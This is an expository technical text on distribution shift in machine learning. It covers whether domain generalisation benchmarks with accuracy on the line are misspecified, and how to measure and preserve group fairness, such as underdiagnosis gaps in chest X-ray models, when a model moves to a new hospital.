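Suppose a researcher plots many models, with source accuracy on one axis and target accuracy on the other. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that for a wide range of shifts the points lie close to a rising straight line. They found it on variants of the photo collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose, and on FMoW and iWildCam from WILDS. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, write the relation as

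$$\left| \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Acc}_S(f)\big) - a\, \Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Acc}_T(f)\big) \right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every model } f$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If $a = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, a model with 84.1% accuracy in the source has 69.1% in the target, and a model with 97.7% in the source has 84.1% in the target. The line therefore allows a large drop in accuracy, but if $a$ is positive and $\varepsilon$ is small, a model that is clearly more accurate than another in the source cannot be less accurate in the target.

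Where the linear relationship between source and target accuracy holds, a developer can improve target accuracy by improving source accuracy, and can use source data to choose between models. This would help explain why ERM is so hard to beat. The relationship applies only to accuracy, since experiments on medical images have found no such relationship for fairness gaps.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) treats the line as a fault in the benchmarks. Researchers designed many domain generalisation methods to ignore spurious features, which predict the label in the source but not reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which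 doctors insert after the diagnosis. The model used the tube as a sign of the illness, so it could miss untreated patients.

Let $f_{\text{all}}$ be the best source model that uses every feature, and $f_{\text{stable}}$ the best one that uses only features whose relation to the label doesn't change. A benchmark can reward ignoring spurious features only if

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f_{\text{stable}}) > \mathrm{Acc}_T(f_{\text{all}})$$

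An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, identifies the condition a benchmark must meet to be a suitable proxy for causal representation learning. The spurious correlation has to reverse in the target or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. Otherwise the benchmark is misspecified for that purpose.

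An invented example shows how weak that is. Let $Y$ be $+1$ for a collapsed lung and $-1$ for a healthy one, with equal numbers of each. The inputs are two scores, $X_1$ for signs in the lung and $X_2$ for signs of a tube. Given $Y$, the scores are independent and normal with variance 1. Both have mean $Y$ in the source. In the target, $X_1$ is unchanged but $X_2$ has mean $\kappa Y$, so $\kappa$ is the share of the tube's predictive strength that remains. The most accurate model in the source adds the two scores and predicts a collapsed lung if the sum is positive. Its accuracy in the target is $\Phi\big((1+\kappa)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, while a model that uses only $X_1$ has accuracy $\Phi(1)$ in both environments.

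| Strength of the tube signal, $\kappa$ | Lung and tube | Lung only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the source) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The tube signal can lose more than half its strength before a model does worse by using it. A benchmark whose target has $\kappa = 0.7$ does shift a spurious feature, but it would still rank the model that relies on tubes above the one that doesn't.

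Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that the linear relationship between source and target accuracy disappears when their conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows this relationship does not meet those conditions. They audited leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation between source and target accuracy of 0.81 on PACS when the target is sketches, and 0.89 on Terra Incognita when the target is one camera location. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already argued that the shift in PACS and VLCS consists mostly of new kinds of image, not changed correlations with the label. The reversed domain of Colored MNIST meets the conditions by design. For real data, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events that naturally break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

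Harmful shifts of this kind may, however, be uncommon. *Understanding Domain Generalization* found that methods which resisted noisy labels better than ERM in synthetic tests did not necessarily beat it on real benchmarks, and conjectured that spurious correlations may hurt ERM less in practice. If so, a benchmark with accuracy on the line represents ordinary shifts fairly, and "misspecified" is too harsh unless the benchmark is meant to test whether a model ignores a spurious cue such as chest tubes.

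The absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark is suitable either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the relation between accuracy in training environments and accuracy in unseen ones negative, so a researcher who finds a negative relation still has to work out its cause.

### Reversed lines inside ordinary benchmarks

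The line also depends on which models and which test examples a researcher includes. Teney and colleagues compared a more varied selection of models in 2023 and found other patterns, including negative ones, on a fraction of real datasets, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recount. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues themselves looked within each target domain for examples on which the line reverses. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

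1. Train between 710 and 4,200 varied models on the source domains. Record each model's source accuracy and which target examples it gets right.
2. For a chosen number of examples $S$, search for the subset on which target accuracy has the lowest correlation with source accuracy.
3. Measure the correlation on that subset again, with models that the search did not use.

The table gives the largest subset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower, so that better source models tended to do worse.

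| Dataset | Target examples | Largest reversed subset | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models learned from four collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth, the target. The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over the whole target, but −0.60 over the selected 55,000 images. Choosing the model with the best source accuracy would have improved accuracy over the whole target but probably reduced it on most of the images.

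A search through a large dataset for a subset where the correlation reverses may find one by chance, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples gave a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the final check used different families of networks.

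A reversal can still have a simpler cause than spurious features. A poor model that always answers "no abnormality" is right on every normal image, while better models will misclassify some of them, so accuracy on a subset made up mostly of normal images could fall as models improve. This is unlikely to explain the X-ray result, because 39% of the selected images were normal, compared with 38% of the full target. The selected images did differ from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in some conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, though with thousands of images even small differences are statistically significant.

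Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that the linear relationship between accuracy in familiar and unseen environments can be an artefact of pooling different kinds of examples. Their method for finding the examples that don't follow this trend needs labels from the unseen environment and results from hundreds of models, so a hospital can't use it in advance to identify the patients for whom a model is likely to fail.

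### Four domains are a small sample

DomainBed's margins of error come from repeated training on the same domains, so they leave out the variation from one environment to another. Suppose a method scores 90%, 80%, 75% and 55% on four held-out domains. The mean is 75% and the standard deviation across domains is 14.7 points, so the standard error of the mean is $14.7/\sqrt{4} = 7.4$ points. With only four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way:

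$$75 \pm 3.18 \times 7.4 \approx 75 \pm 23$$

The average over all environments of this kind could therefore be anywhere from 52% to 98%. For a single new environment the interval is wider still, because that environment has its own variation:

$$75 \pm 3.18 \times 14.7 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 75 \pm 52$$

This range runs from 23% to beyond 100%, so it provides almost no information about the average. A researcher would need about 36 domains with the same spread to estimate the average to within 5 points.

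Real scores vary about as much. Yu and colleagues trained the whole network and report accuracies of 73.5%, 66.3%, 96.9% and 71.7% on the four domains of VLCS. They give a mean of 77.1% with an error of 1.0 point, but the standard error across the four domains is 6.8 points.

Comparisons between methods are more precise, because both methods are tested on the same domains. Suppose a second method scores 95%, 81%, 78% and 54%. Its mean is 77%, and its differences from the first method are +5, +1, +3 and −1. These differences have a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, so the second method leads by $2 \pm 4.1$ points. The interval still includes zero, and reducing the margin of error to 1 point would take about 29 domains. Many published leads on PACS or VLCS are smaller than 2 points.

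These intervals assume that the domains are independent random draws from a larger population, as in Blanchard and colleagues' theory. That assumption is reasonable for patients or wildlife cameras, but poor for photos, art, cartoons and sketches, which researchers picked because they look different. The scores also aren't fully independent, because the training sets overlap. The intervals are therefore a rough guide to how little four domains can show.

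Testing on more domains would give a more precise average, but a developer may need a guarantee for a particular place. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) distinguishes theory that follows Blanchard and colleagues from work that bounds the error on a single unseen domain with the worst possible shift. Even a precise average over 300 cameras does not bound the error on the next camera in this way.

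### Gains that remain after equal tuning

In DomainBed, most of the apparent progress over ERM on images disappeared when all methods were tuned equally. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets and 95 combinations of source and target. Dong and colleagues ran each method on each dataset with its default settings and ten random ones, chose the best using source data, and retrained it with two more random seeds. They trained 7,402 networks in total.

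The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for models trained on more than one source domain. The action recognition rows use video, sound and optical flow (a record of movement between frames). The last column is for a model trained on the target domain.

| Task | ERM | Weakest specialised method | Best specialised method | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in unseen kitchens | 63.0 | 63.7 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
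| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9 | 69.1 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in videos from another dataset | 65.6 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that no method is consistently the best. The second point is well supported. One method, MBCD, performed best on kitchen data with video and sound but worst on motor faults, where a developer who had chosen it for its kitchen results would have done better with ERM.

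"Marginal" understates the gains, though. The best method beat ERM by 5.1 points in kitchens and 8.3 points on motor faults, and every specialised method beat ERM in both action recognition rows. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, so following one method throughout is fairer. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT each had a higher mean accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of task and input type in the multi-source tests. MOOSA, which adds self-supervised puzzles to the training, led ERM by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Some of the progress therefore seems real, even if equal tuning makes it smaller and less uniform than separate papers suggest.

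Comparing a method with a model trained on the target is also informative. The best method closed 44% of the gap between ERM and that model in unseen kitchens, but only 10% for sentiment. On motor faults, it still made more than 20 errors per 100 cases, while the model trained on the target made almost none.

### What a reader may conclude from a high score

A high score shows that one training procedure, starting from one pretrained network, produced a model that is accurate on the target domains tested. If several methods were tuned equally and one leads on most targets, it is a sensible first choice for similar shifts. A score can show whether the model ignores a misleading cue only if the benchmark includes a target where using the cue lowers accuracy.

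A benchmark score can't be used to forecast a model's accuracy at a new hospital. Researchers have proposed ways to predict accuracy in a new environment from unlabelled data. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they work on synthetic corruptions of images but generally fail on natural shifts. Testing the model on labelled cases from the new hospital is more reliable. If it is right on 85% of 400 randomly chosen patients there, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points, compared with 23 points for the average over four benchmark domains in the example above.

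## Measuring group fairness in an unseen environment

A hospital that tests a model on its own labelled patients can also use them to compare the model's errors between groups. It should choose which error rate to compare and which decision threshold to use before it sees the results, because either choice can change whether the model appears fair.

### Choose the error rate from the harm

A screening model's worst mistake is usually to call an ill patient healthy, because that patient may then go untreated. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) uses the term underdiagnosis for this mistake. The hospital should therefore compare the share of ill patients the model misses in each group. On a comment platform, the main harm may instead be the removal of harmless comments, in which case the platform should compare false-positive rates.

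A model that predicts a disease makes a false negative when it misses the illness. Chest X-ray collections also have a "no finding" label for scans without any abnormality, and a model that predicts this label makes a false positive when it clears an ill patient. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares false-negative rates for three conditions and false-positive rates for "no finding".

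False alarms matter too, since they lead to unnecessary tests. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) measured both missed illness and false alarms on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. The rate of missed illness differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed illness tended to have fewer false alarms, as one would expect if a single threshold is stricter for some groups.

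### Fix the decision threshold

Most models output a score and flag a patient if it exceeds a threshold. Suppose the score $p$ is an accurate probability of illness. Flagging the patient is worthwhile if the expected cost of a missed illness, $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm, $(1-p)\,c_{\text{alarm}}$. This gives the threshold

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

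If a missed illness and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the default in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026). If a missed illness is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

A new hospital can keep the threshold that the developer set on source data or reset it on its own patients, and this choice can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose that the new hospital's scores, on an arbitrary scale, are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 for healthy patients, 2 for ill men and 1.5 for ill women.

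| Threshold | Healthy patients flagged | Ill men detected | Ill women detected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the model passes at a threshold of 0 and fails at 1. If the hospital lowers the source threshold from 1 to 0 to miss fewer patients, the gap mostly disappears, although the model is no better at telling ill women from healthy ones. Raising the source threshold from 0 to 1 to avoid false alarms opens a 15-point gap.

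Keeping the source threshold shows how the model will perform if the hospital installs it as supplied, so it is the better default. A hospital that intends to reset the threshold should report the gap at both settings. It should also choose the new threshold on one set of patients and measure the gap on another.

Comparisons between methods can mislead when the methods use different thresholds. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compared a method that adjusts thresholds to satisfy equalised odds with others that kept their default threshold. Accuracy in the worst group seemed to drop under the adjusted thresholds, but much of the drop came from the change of threshold rather than a real loss to that group. Balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight, made the comparison more stable.

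### Report each group's rate beside the gap

A gap can close because the model gets worse for the better-served group. Suppose a model detects 90% of ill men and 80% of ill women in the source, and 75% of both in the target. The gap falls from 10 points to zero, but the model now misses 15 more of every 100 ill men and 5 more of every 100 ill women. Researchers call this levelling down, and Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equalised odds often causes it.

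A change of threshold can have the same effect. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), the accuracy gap between groups shrank as the threshold rose, while accuracy in the worst group fell sharply. The gap in false-positive rates approached zero, probably because a model that flags hardly anyone produces few false positives in any group. The gap in false-negative rates approached 100 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the false-positive gap would have judged the model fair at the thresholds where it missed the most cases in some groups.

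### Collect enough cases from every group

A fairness test needs more patients than an accuracy test, because a group's detection rate depends only on the ill patients in that group. If the model detects shares $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_0$ of the $n_1$ and $n_0$ ill patients in two groups, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$(\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_0) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_1(1-\hat{p}_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\hat{p}_0(1-\hat{p}_0)}{n_0}}$$

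In this example, the detection rates are 90% for men and 80% for women. The last column of the table gives the average absolute gap that would arise by chance in a test if the true rate were 85% for both groups.

| Ill patients per group | Standard error, points | 95% interval for the gap, points | Average chance gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 | −2.7 to 22.7 | 5.2 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 6.0 to 14.0 | 1.6 |

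With 60 ill patients per group, the hospital can't tell a fair model from one that detects illness 20 percentage points more often in men. With 600, it can be fairly confident that there is a gap, but it can't tell whether the gap is closer to 6 points or 14. A margin of error of 2 points would take about 2,400 ill patients per group. If 5% of patients have the illness, finding 600 ill men and 600 ill women means testing about 24,000 people.

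Public datasets are often too small for measuring group fairness in an unseen environment. Yang and colleagues' target data included VinDr, a collection of 6,354 images from Hanoi. About 44 of these (0.7%), counting both sexes, show a collapsed lung.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, report an interval for every group. On CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, their model recognised 79% of the "no finding" scans from White patients (interval 77% to 80%) and 84% of those from Black patients (80% to 88%). The interval for Black patients is wider because the test data included only 312 such scans from them, compared with 2,509 from White patients. By the formula above, the difference is 5 ± 4.4 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats scans as independent and the test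 set has about three scans per patient. Resampling whole patients would account for this dependence.

Comparing the best and worst of many groups also exaggerates the gap, since small groups are more likely to have extreme rates by chance. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) measured underdiagnosis this way across combinations of sex and race. For a model trained only on real images, the gap was 26.0 points on MIMIC-CXR (21.3 to 30.7) and 12.3 points on CheXpert (9.6 to 15.0). Chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

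A large sample doesn't remove selection bias. If doctors confirm the diagnosis only for patients whom the model flags, for example, the data will contain no missed cases and the detection rate will appear to be 100%. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparisons between groups may be invalid under selection bias unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection happened.

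The hospital then has to decide whether to act on a gap. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) compared rules for making this decision in five simulated target settings. A rule based on both the size of the gap and the statistical evidence had a lower cost in all five than one based on size alone. But when the bias was very rare, the calibrated version of the first rule triggered intervention too late, and its cost was about 54% above the best achievable. An interval that includes zero may therefore mean only that the hospital needs more data.

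### Measure the gap on fresh source data

A gap between groups that appears in a new hospital may already have existed in the source hospitals. A model trained to treat groups equally can have a small gap on the training records and a larger one on new records from the same hospitals. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this fairness overfitting, which involves no distribution shift.

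Measuring the gap on the training data, on fresh source data and in the target separates the effect of overfitting from that of the shift. If the gap is 2 points on the training data, 6 on fresh source data and 9 in the target, overfitting accounts for 4 points of the increase and the shift for 3. A developer who compared only the training data with the target would attribute all 7 points to the shift.

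Laakom and colleagues tested ordinary ERM training and three methods that penalise unfairness on COMPAS, the reoffending records. All four overfitted, most noticeably with little training data, and some of the fairness methods overfitted more than ERM did. For the demographic parity gap, with predictions between 0 and 1, one form of their bound is

$$\text{overfitting} \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)^2\right] I(W; V)}$$

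Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of training records in the two groups, and $n$ is their sum. The mutual information $I(W;V)$ measures how much the trained model $W$ reveals about its training inputs and their group labels $V$, so a model that memorises its data has a looser bound. The fraction terms also loosen the bound when the groups differ in size. With 1,000 records and the same mutual information, a 900–100 split gives a bound about 2.7 times as large as an even split.

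This led them to try drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and gender as the attribute, the demographic parity gap on test data fell from 2.6 to 0.3 points for one fairness method and from 9.8 to 0.8 for a second, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for a third. These are gaps on test data, not differences between test and training data, so balancing may have made the models fairer on both. Without balancing, the second method's gap was 10.1 points with only 250 records, almost the same as with 2,500. Overfitting should shrink as the data grow, so it probably wasn't the main cause of that method's gap.

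### Split the target gap into its parts

Once the hospital has a gap from fresh source data, it can work out how much each group's performance changed. Let $r_d(a)$ be the error rate of group $a$ in domain $d$, and let $G_d = r_d(1) - r_d(0)$ be the gap with its sign. Adding and subtracting the source rates gives

$$\begin{aligned}
G_T &= r_T(1) - r_T(0) \\
&= \underbrace{r_S(1) - r_S(0)}_{\text{source gap}} + \underbrace{r_T(1) - r_S(1)}_{\text{change for group 1}} - \underbrace{\big(r_T(0) - r_S(0)\big)}_{\text{change for group 0}}
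\end{aligned}$$

The sign of the gap matters because a gap that moves from −4 points in one domain to +4 in the other has the same absolute size in both, even though one group has gained 8 points relative to the other.

Yang and colleagues applied this decomposition to an ERM model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" and tested on MIMIC-CXR. The gap in false-positive rates between women and men went from −0.1 points on CheXpert to 3.2 on MIMIC-CXR, where the model missed findings more often in women. The rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Almost all of the new gap therefore comes from these unequal increases, and a fairness check on CheXpert would not have revealed it.

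The published figures sum to 3.0 (−0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8), not 3.2. Rounding could explain the difference only if all three were rounded down by the full 0.05, which would make the true sum 3.15, the lowest value that rounds to 3.2. A reversed sign is more likely, since a source gap of +0.1 would give exactly 3.2. The conclusion is the same in either case.

The threshold is a bigger uncertainty. Yang and colleagues say they chose each dataset's threshold to maximise the F1 score. But in their 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, they attribute the changed error rates to a "shift in the operating point", so it is unclear whether they reset the threshold for this test. "No finding" applies to 10.0% of the CheXpert images and 39.8% of the MIMIC-CXR images. Maximising F1 favours a lower threshold when a label is more common, so a reset alone could have raised the false-positive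 rate for both sexes.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a model on CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, but they used a different model and apparently reset the threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20% on each test set. The rate was 20% for both sexes on CheXpert, and 21% for women and 19% for men on MIMIC-CXR. The gap grew from 0 to 2 points because the rate rose by 1 point for women and fell by 1 point for men (0 + 1 − (−1) = 2). A model trained on MIMIC-CXR had the same rates there, so some of the gap may come from the MIMIC-CXR patients rather than from the move between hospitals.

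The decomposition shows which group's error rate changed, but not why. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) investigates the cause with statistical tests of what differs between the environments.

### Choose between calibration and equalised odds

If an illness becomes more or less common in one group, the hospital may have to choose between calibration and equalised odds. Suppose a model's scores have a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1, in both sexes. In the source, half the men and half the women are ill. The developer converts the scores into accurate probabilities and flags patients above 50%, meaning a score above 1. The model detects 84.1% of ill patients and flags 15.9% of healthy ones in both sexes, so it satisfies both calibration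 by group and equalised odds.

In the target, half of the men but only 20% of the women are ill, and nothing else has changed. As in the earlier example with these base rates, equalised odds still holds, but the probabilities for women are now too high. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* gives a correction for each group, which in terms of odds is

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{p_S}{1-p_S} \times \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

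where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the shares of the group that are ill in the source and the target. For women the last factor is 0.25, so a woman to whom the model gives a 50% risk really has a 20% risk.

If the hospital corrects the probabilities and still flags everyone above 50%, a woman needs a score of 1.69 rather than 1 to be flagged. The model then detects only 62.1% of ill women, compared with 84.1% of ill men, which violates equalised odds. The hospital could restore equal error rates by flagging women above 20% and men above 50%. But then a woman with a 30% risk would get a follow-up examination and a man with the same risk would not.

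*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* recounts 2017 results by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, which showed that these kinds of criteria are incompatible except in special cases. Pfohl and colleagues add that even a model that makes the best possible predictions for every group will generally have unequal error rates if the illness is more common in some groups than in others. A gap in error rates therefore doesn't prove that a model was badly trained. Liu and colleagues' tests included an untrained network that was well calibrated, so calibration doesn't prove that a model is good.

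Among Yang and colleagues' models for "no finding", those with smaller gaps in false-positive rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.85. If doctors read the probability and make the decision themselves, calibration should probably take priority. If the model's yes-or-no output determines who gets examined, the rate of missed illness (here, false positives) matters more.

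### Account for patients whose group nobody recorded

A hospital can't compute a fairness gap for an attribute missing from its records. Of the six X-ray collections Yang and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race, so the other four can't be used to test whether fairness between racial groups carries over. An audit should list such a gap as unmeasured, so that nobody takes the missing result to mean the model is fair.

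When group membership is missing for some patients, the gap between groups can be calculated as a range but not as a single figure. Suppose a model detects 340 of 400 ill patients recorded as White (85%) and 80 of 100 recorded as Black (80%). It also detects 30 of another 50 ill patients whose race was not recorded. Assume for simplicity that these 50 are all either Black or White. If the 20 missed patients are Black and the 30 detected ones are White, the detection rates are 86.0% for White patients and 66.7% for Black patients, a gap of 19.4 points. If the missed patients are White and the detected ones are Black, the rate is 3.7 points higher for Black patients. Missing records for 9% of the ill patients therefore make the direction of a 5-point gap uncertain, even before sampling error.

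### List the gaps domain by domain

Suppose the gap between men and women is +8, −7, +1 and −2 points in four target hospitals. The average is zero because gaps in opposite directions cancel. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 4.5 points, which is within a tolerance of 5 even though two of the four hospitals exceed that tolerance. Because the favoured group changes between hospitals, a correction that helps women in one could widen the gap in another, and the average absolute gap doesn't show this.

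Some measures discard the direction of a disparity before any averaging. Lin and colleagues describe their facial image data with a disparate impact score, the ratio of the two groups' positive label rates. They invert any ratio above 1, so a domain scores 0.5 whether the first group has the positive label half as often as the second or twice as often.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* tests models on US census data and reports the equalised odds gap for each held-out state, rather than a single average. It also reports how far the worst state is from the level of unfairness the developer had aimed for. ERM's unfairness varied little with the states' demographic make-up, but it was further from the intended level than the proposed method's. A model can be equally unfair everywhere, so a developer needs to check the size of the gap in each domain as well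 as how much it varies.

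## Conditions under which fairness carries over, and methods built on them

A hospital without labelled patient data can't measure a model's fairness gap. If it wants to use the model anyway, it needs a better reason than accuracy alone to believe that fairness on the source data will carry over to its own patients.

### How much unfairness high accuracy allows

Suppose somebody could guarantee the model's overall error rate $e$ in the target. Divide the patients into cells by group and true label, such as ill women. Cell $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of all patients and has error rate $r_k$. Then, for any one cell $j$,

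$$e = \sum_k p_k r_k \ge p_j r_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_j \le \frac{e}{p_j}$$

With 5% error overall, the model can misclassify half of a cell that holds 10% of the patients. For example, if the source and target each have 1,000 patients, including 100 ill women and 100 ill men, the model makes 50 errors in each. In the source, it could miss 5 ill women and 5 ill men and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 healthy patients, with a 5% error rate in every cell. In the target, all 50 errors could be missed ill women. The model would still be 95% accurate, but it would detect every ill man and only half of the ill women.

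If the smallest cell holds 10% of the data, accuracy alone guarantees an equalised odds gap of at most 5 points only if the error rate is 0.5% or lower. If half of the patients are women and 2% of the women are ill, the limit is 5 errors in 10,000 patients.

High accuracy can guarantee a demographic parity gap when illness rates differ between groups. If a model has error rate $e$, the share of group $a$ that it flags differs from the share that is ill by at most $e/P(A=a)$. Suppose a target hospital has equal numbers of men and women, and 50% of the men and 20% of the women are ill. Any model with 5% error then has a demographic parity gap of between 20 and 40 percentage points.

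### Conditions that keep a gap unchanged

*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the gap itself stays the same. Here $V$ denotes the inputs the model uses, and $S$ denotes the environment, which is either the source or the target. (The paper uses $\mathbf{S}$ for the inputs and $C$ for the environment.) The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of".

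| Condition | In the hospital example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| $V \perp S \mid A$ | Women's inputs have the same distribution in both hospitals, and so do men's | Demographic parity gap |
| $V \perp S \mid A, Y$ | The same holds separately for ill women, healthy women, ill men and healthy men | Equalised odds gap |
| $Y \perp S \mid V$ | Patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both hospitals | Error rate at each value of the inputs |

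The proof for demographic parity takes one line. The model flags a patient exactly when $f(v)=1$, so

$$P(f(V)=1 \mid A=a, S=s) = \sum_{v:\,f(v)=1} P(V=v \mid A=a, S=s) = \sum_{v:\,f(v)=1} P(V=v \mid A=a)$$

The second step uses the condition. The right-hand side does not depend on the environment $s$, so each group's positive rate, and therefore the gap between the groups, is the same in both hospitals. Conditioning every probability in this line on $Y=y$ as well proves the result for equalised odds. Equal opportunity needs the condition only for $Y=1$.

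Under the third condition, the error rate among patients with inputs $v$ is $1 - P(Y=f(v) \mid V=v)$, which also doesn't depend on $s$. Overall error can still change, because inputs that make diagnosis hard may be more common in the target.

The third condition, which covariate shift satisfies, protects neither fairness gap. For example, a model might flag every patient with a certain blood marker. For both sexes and in both hospitals, 80% of patients with the marker are ill, compared with 20% of those without it. In the source hospital, half of the men and half of the women have the marker. In the target hospital, half of the men still have it, but only 20% of the women do.

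| | Men in both hospitals, and women in the source | Women in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Actually ill | 50% | 32% |
| Ill patients detected | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% | 5.9% |
| Correct predictions | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is 80% for every group in both hospitals, and a risk score of 80% or 20% would be calibrated in each group. But the demographic parity gap and the gap in true-positive rates both rise from zero in one hospital to 30 points in the other. A developer who checked only worst-group accuracy and calibration would see no change.

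Singh and colleagues' own counterexample shows that the loss of fairness has no upper limit when the score is unbounded. It has one feature $X$ and an outcome $Y = X + A + \text{noise}$ in both environments. In the target, $X$ shifts by a constant $c$ for one group only. A linear model $\beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \beta_2 A$ then has a gap of $|\beta_1(1+c) + \beta_2|$ between the groups' average predictions. Setting $\beta_2 = -\beta_1$ removes the gap in the source, where $c=0$, but leaves a gap of $|\beta_1 c|$ in the target, and the source data contain no information about $c$.

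### Choosing inputs that satisfy the conditions

A developer can't make two hospitals alike, but can leave out the inputs that differ between them. Singh and colleagues build their method on this idea:

1. Draw a causal graph of the inputs, the sensitive attribute and the label, with arrows from the environment to everything it may change.
2. Train a model on each subset of the inputs and rank the subsets by error on source data.
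3. Starting with the most accurate subset, look for the first one for which the graph implies both $Y \perp S \mid V$ and the condition for the chosen fairness measure.
4. Train the final model on that subset with a fairness constraint. If no subset qualifies, return no model.

A simulation illustrates this by diagnosing flu from a patient's temperature, exposure risk and age group. The sites differ in how well they measure temperature and in their mix of adults and children. Leaving out temperature kept accuracy stable under large shifts but made the model less fair than one that used all the variables. Adding the fairness constraint kept accuracy stable and the fairness gap small. When the shift was small, though, leaving out temperature reduced accuracy.

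Singh and colleagues also tested the method on about 24,000 intensive care patients, predicting acute kidney injury. They removed half of the women from the source data and deleted a blood test from half of the target records. The fairness constraint reduced the largest equalised odds violation in the target by 47% and lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.8%. Both shifts were artificial, and they acknowledge that deleting values also tests how well the model handles missing data.

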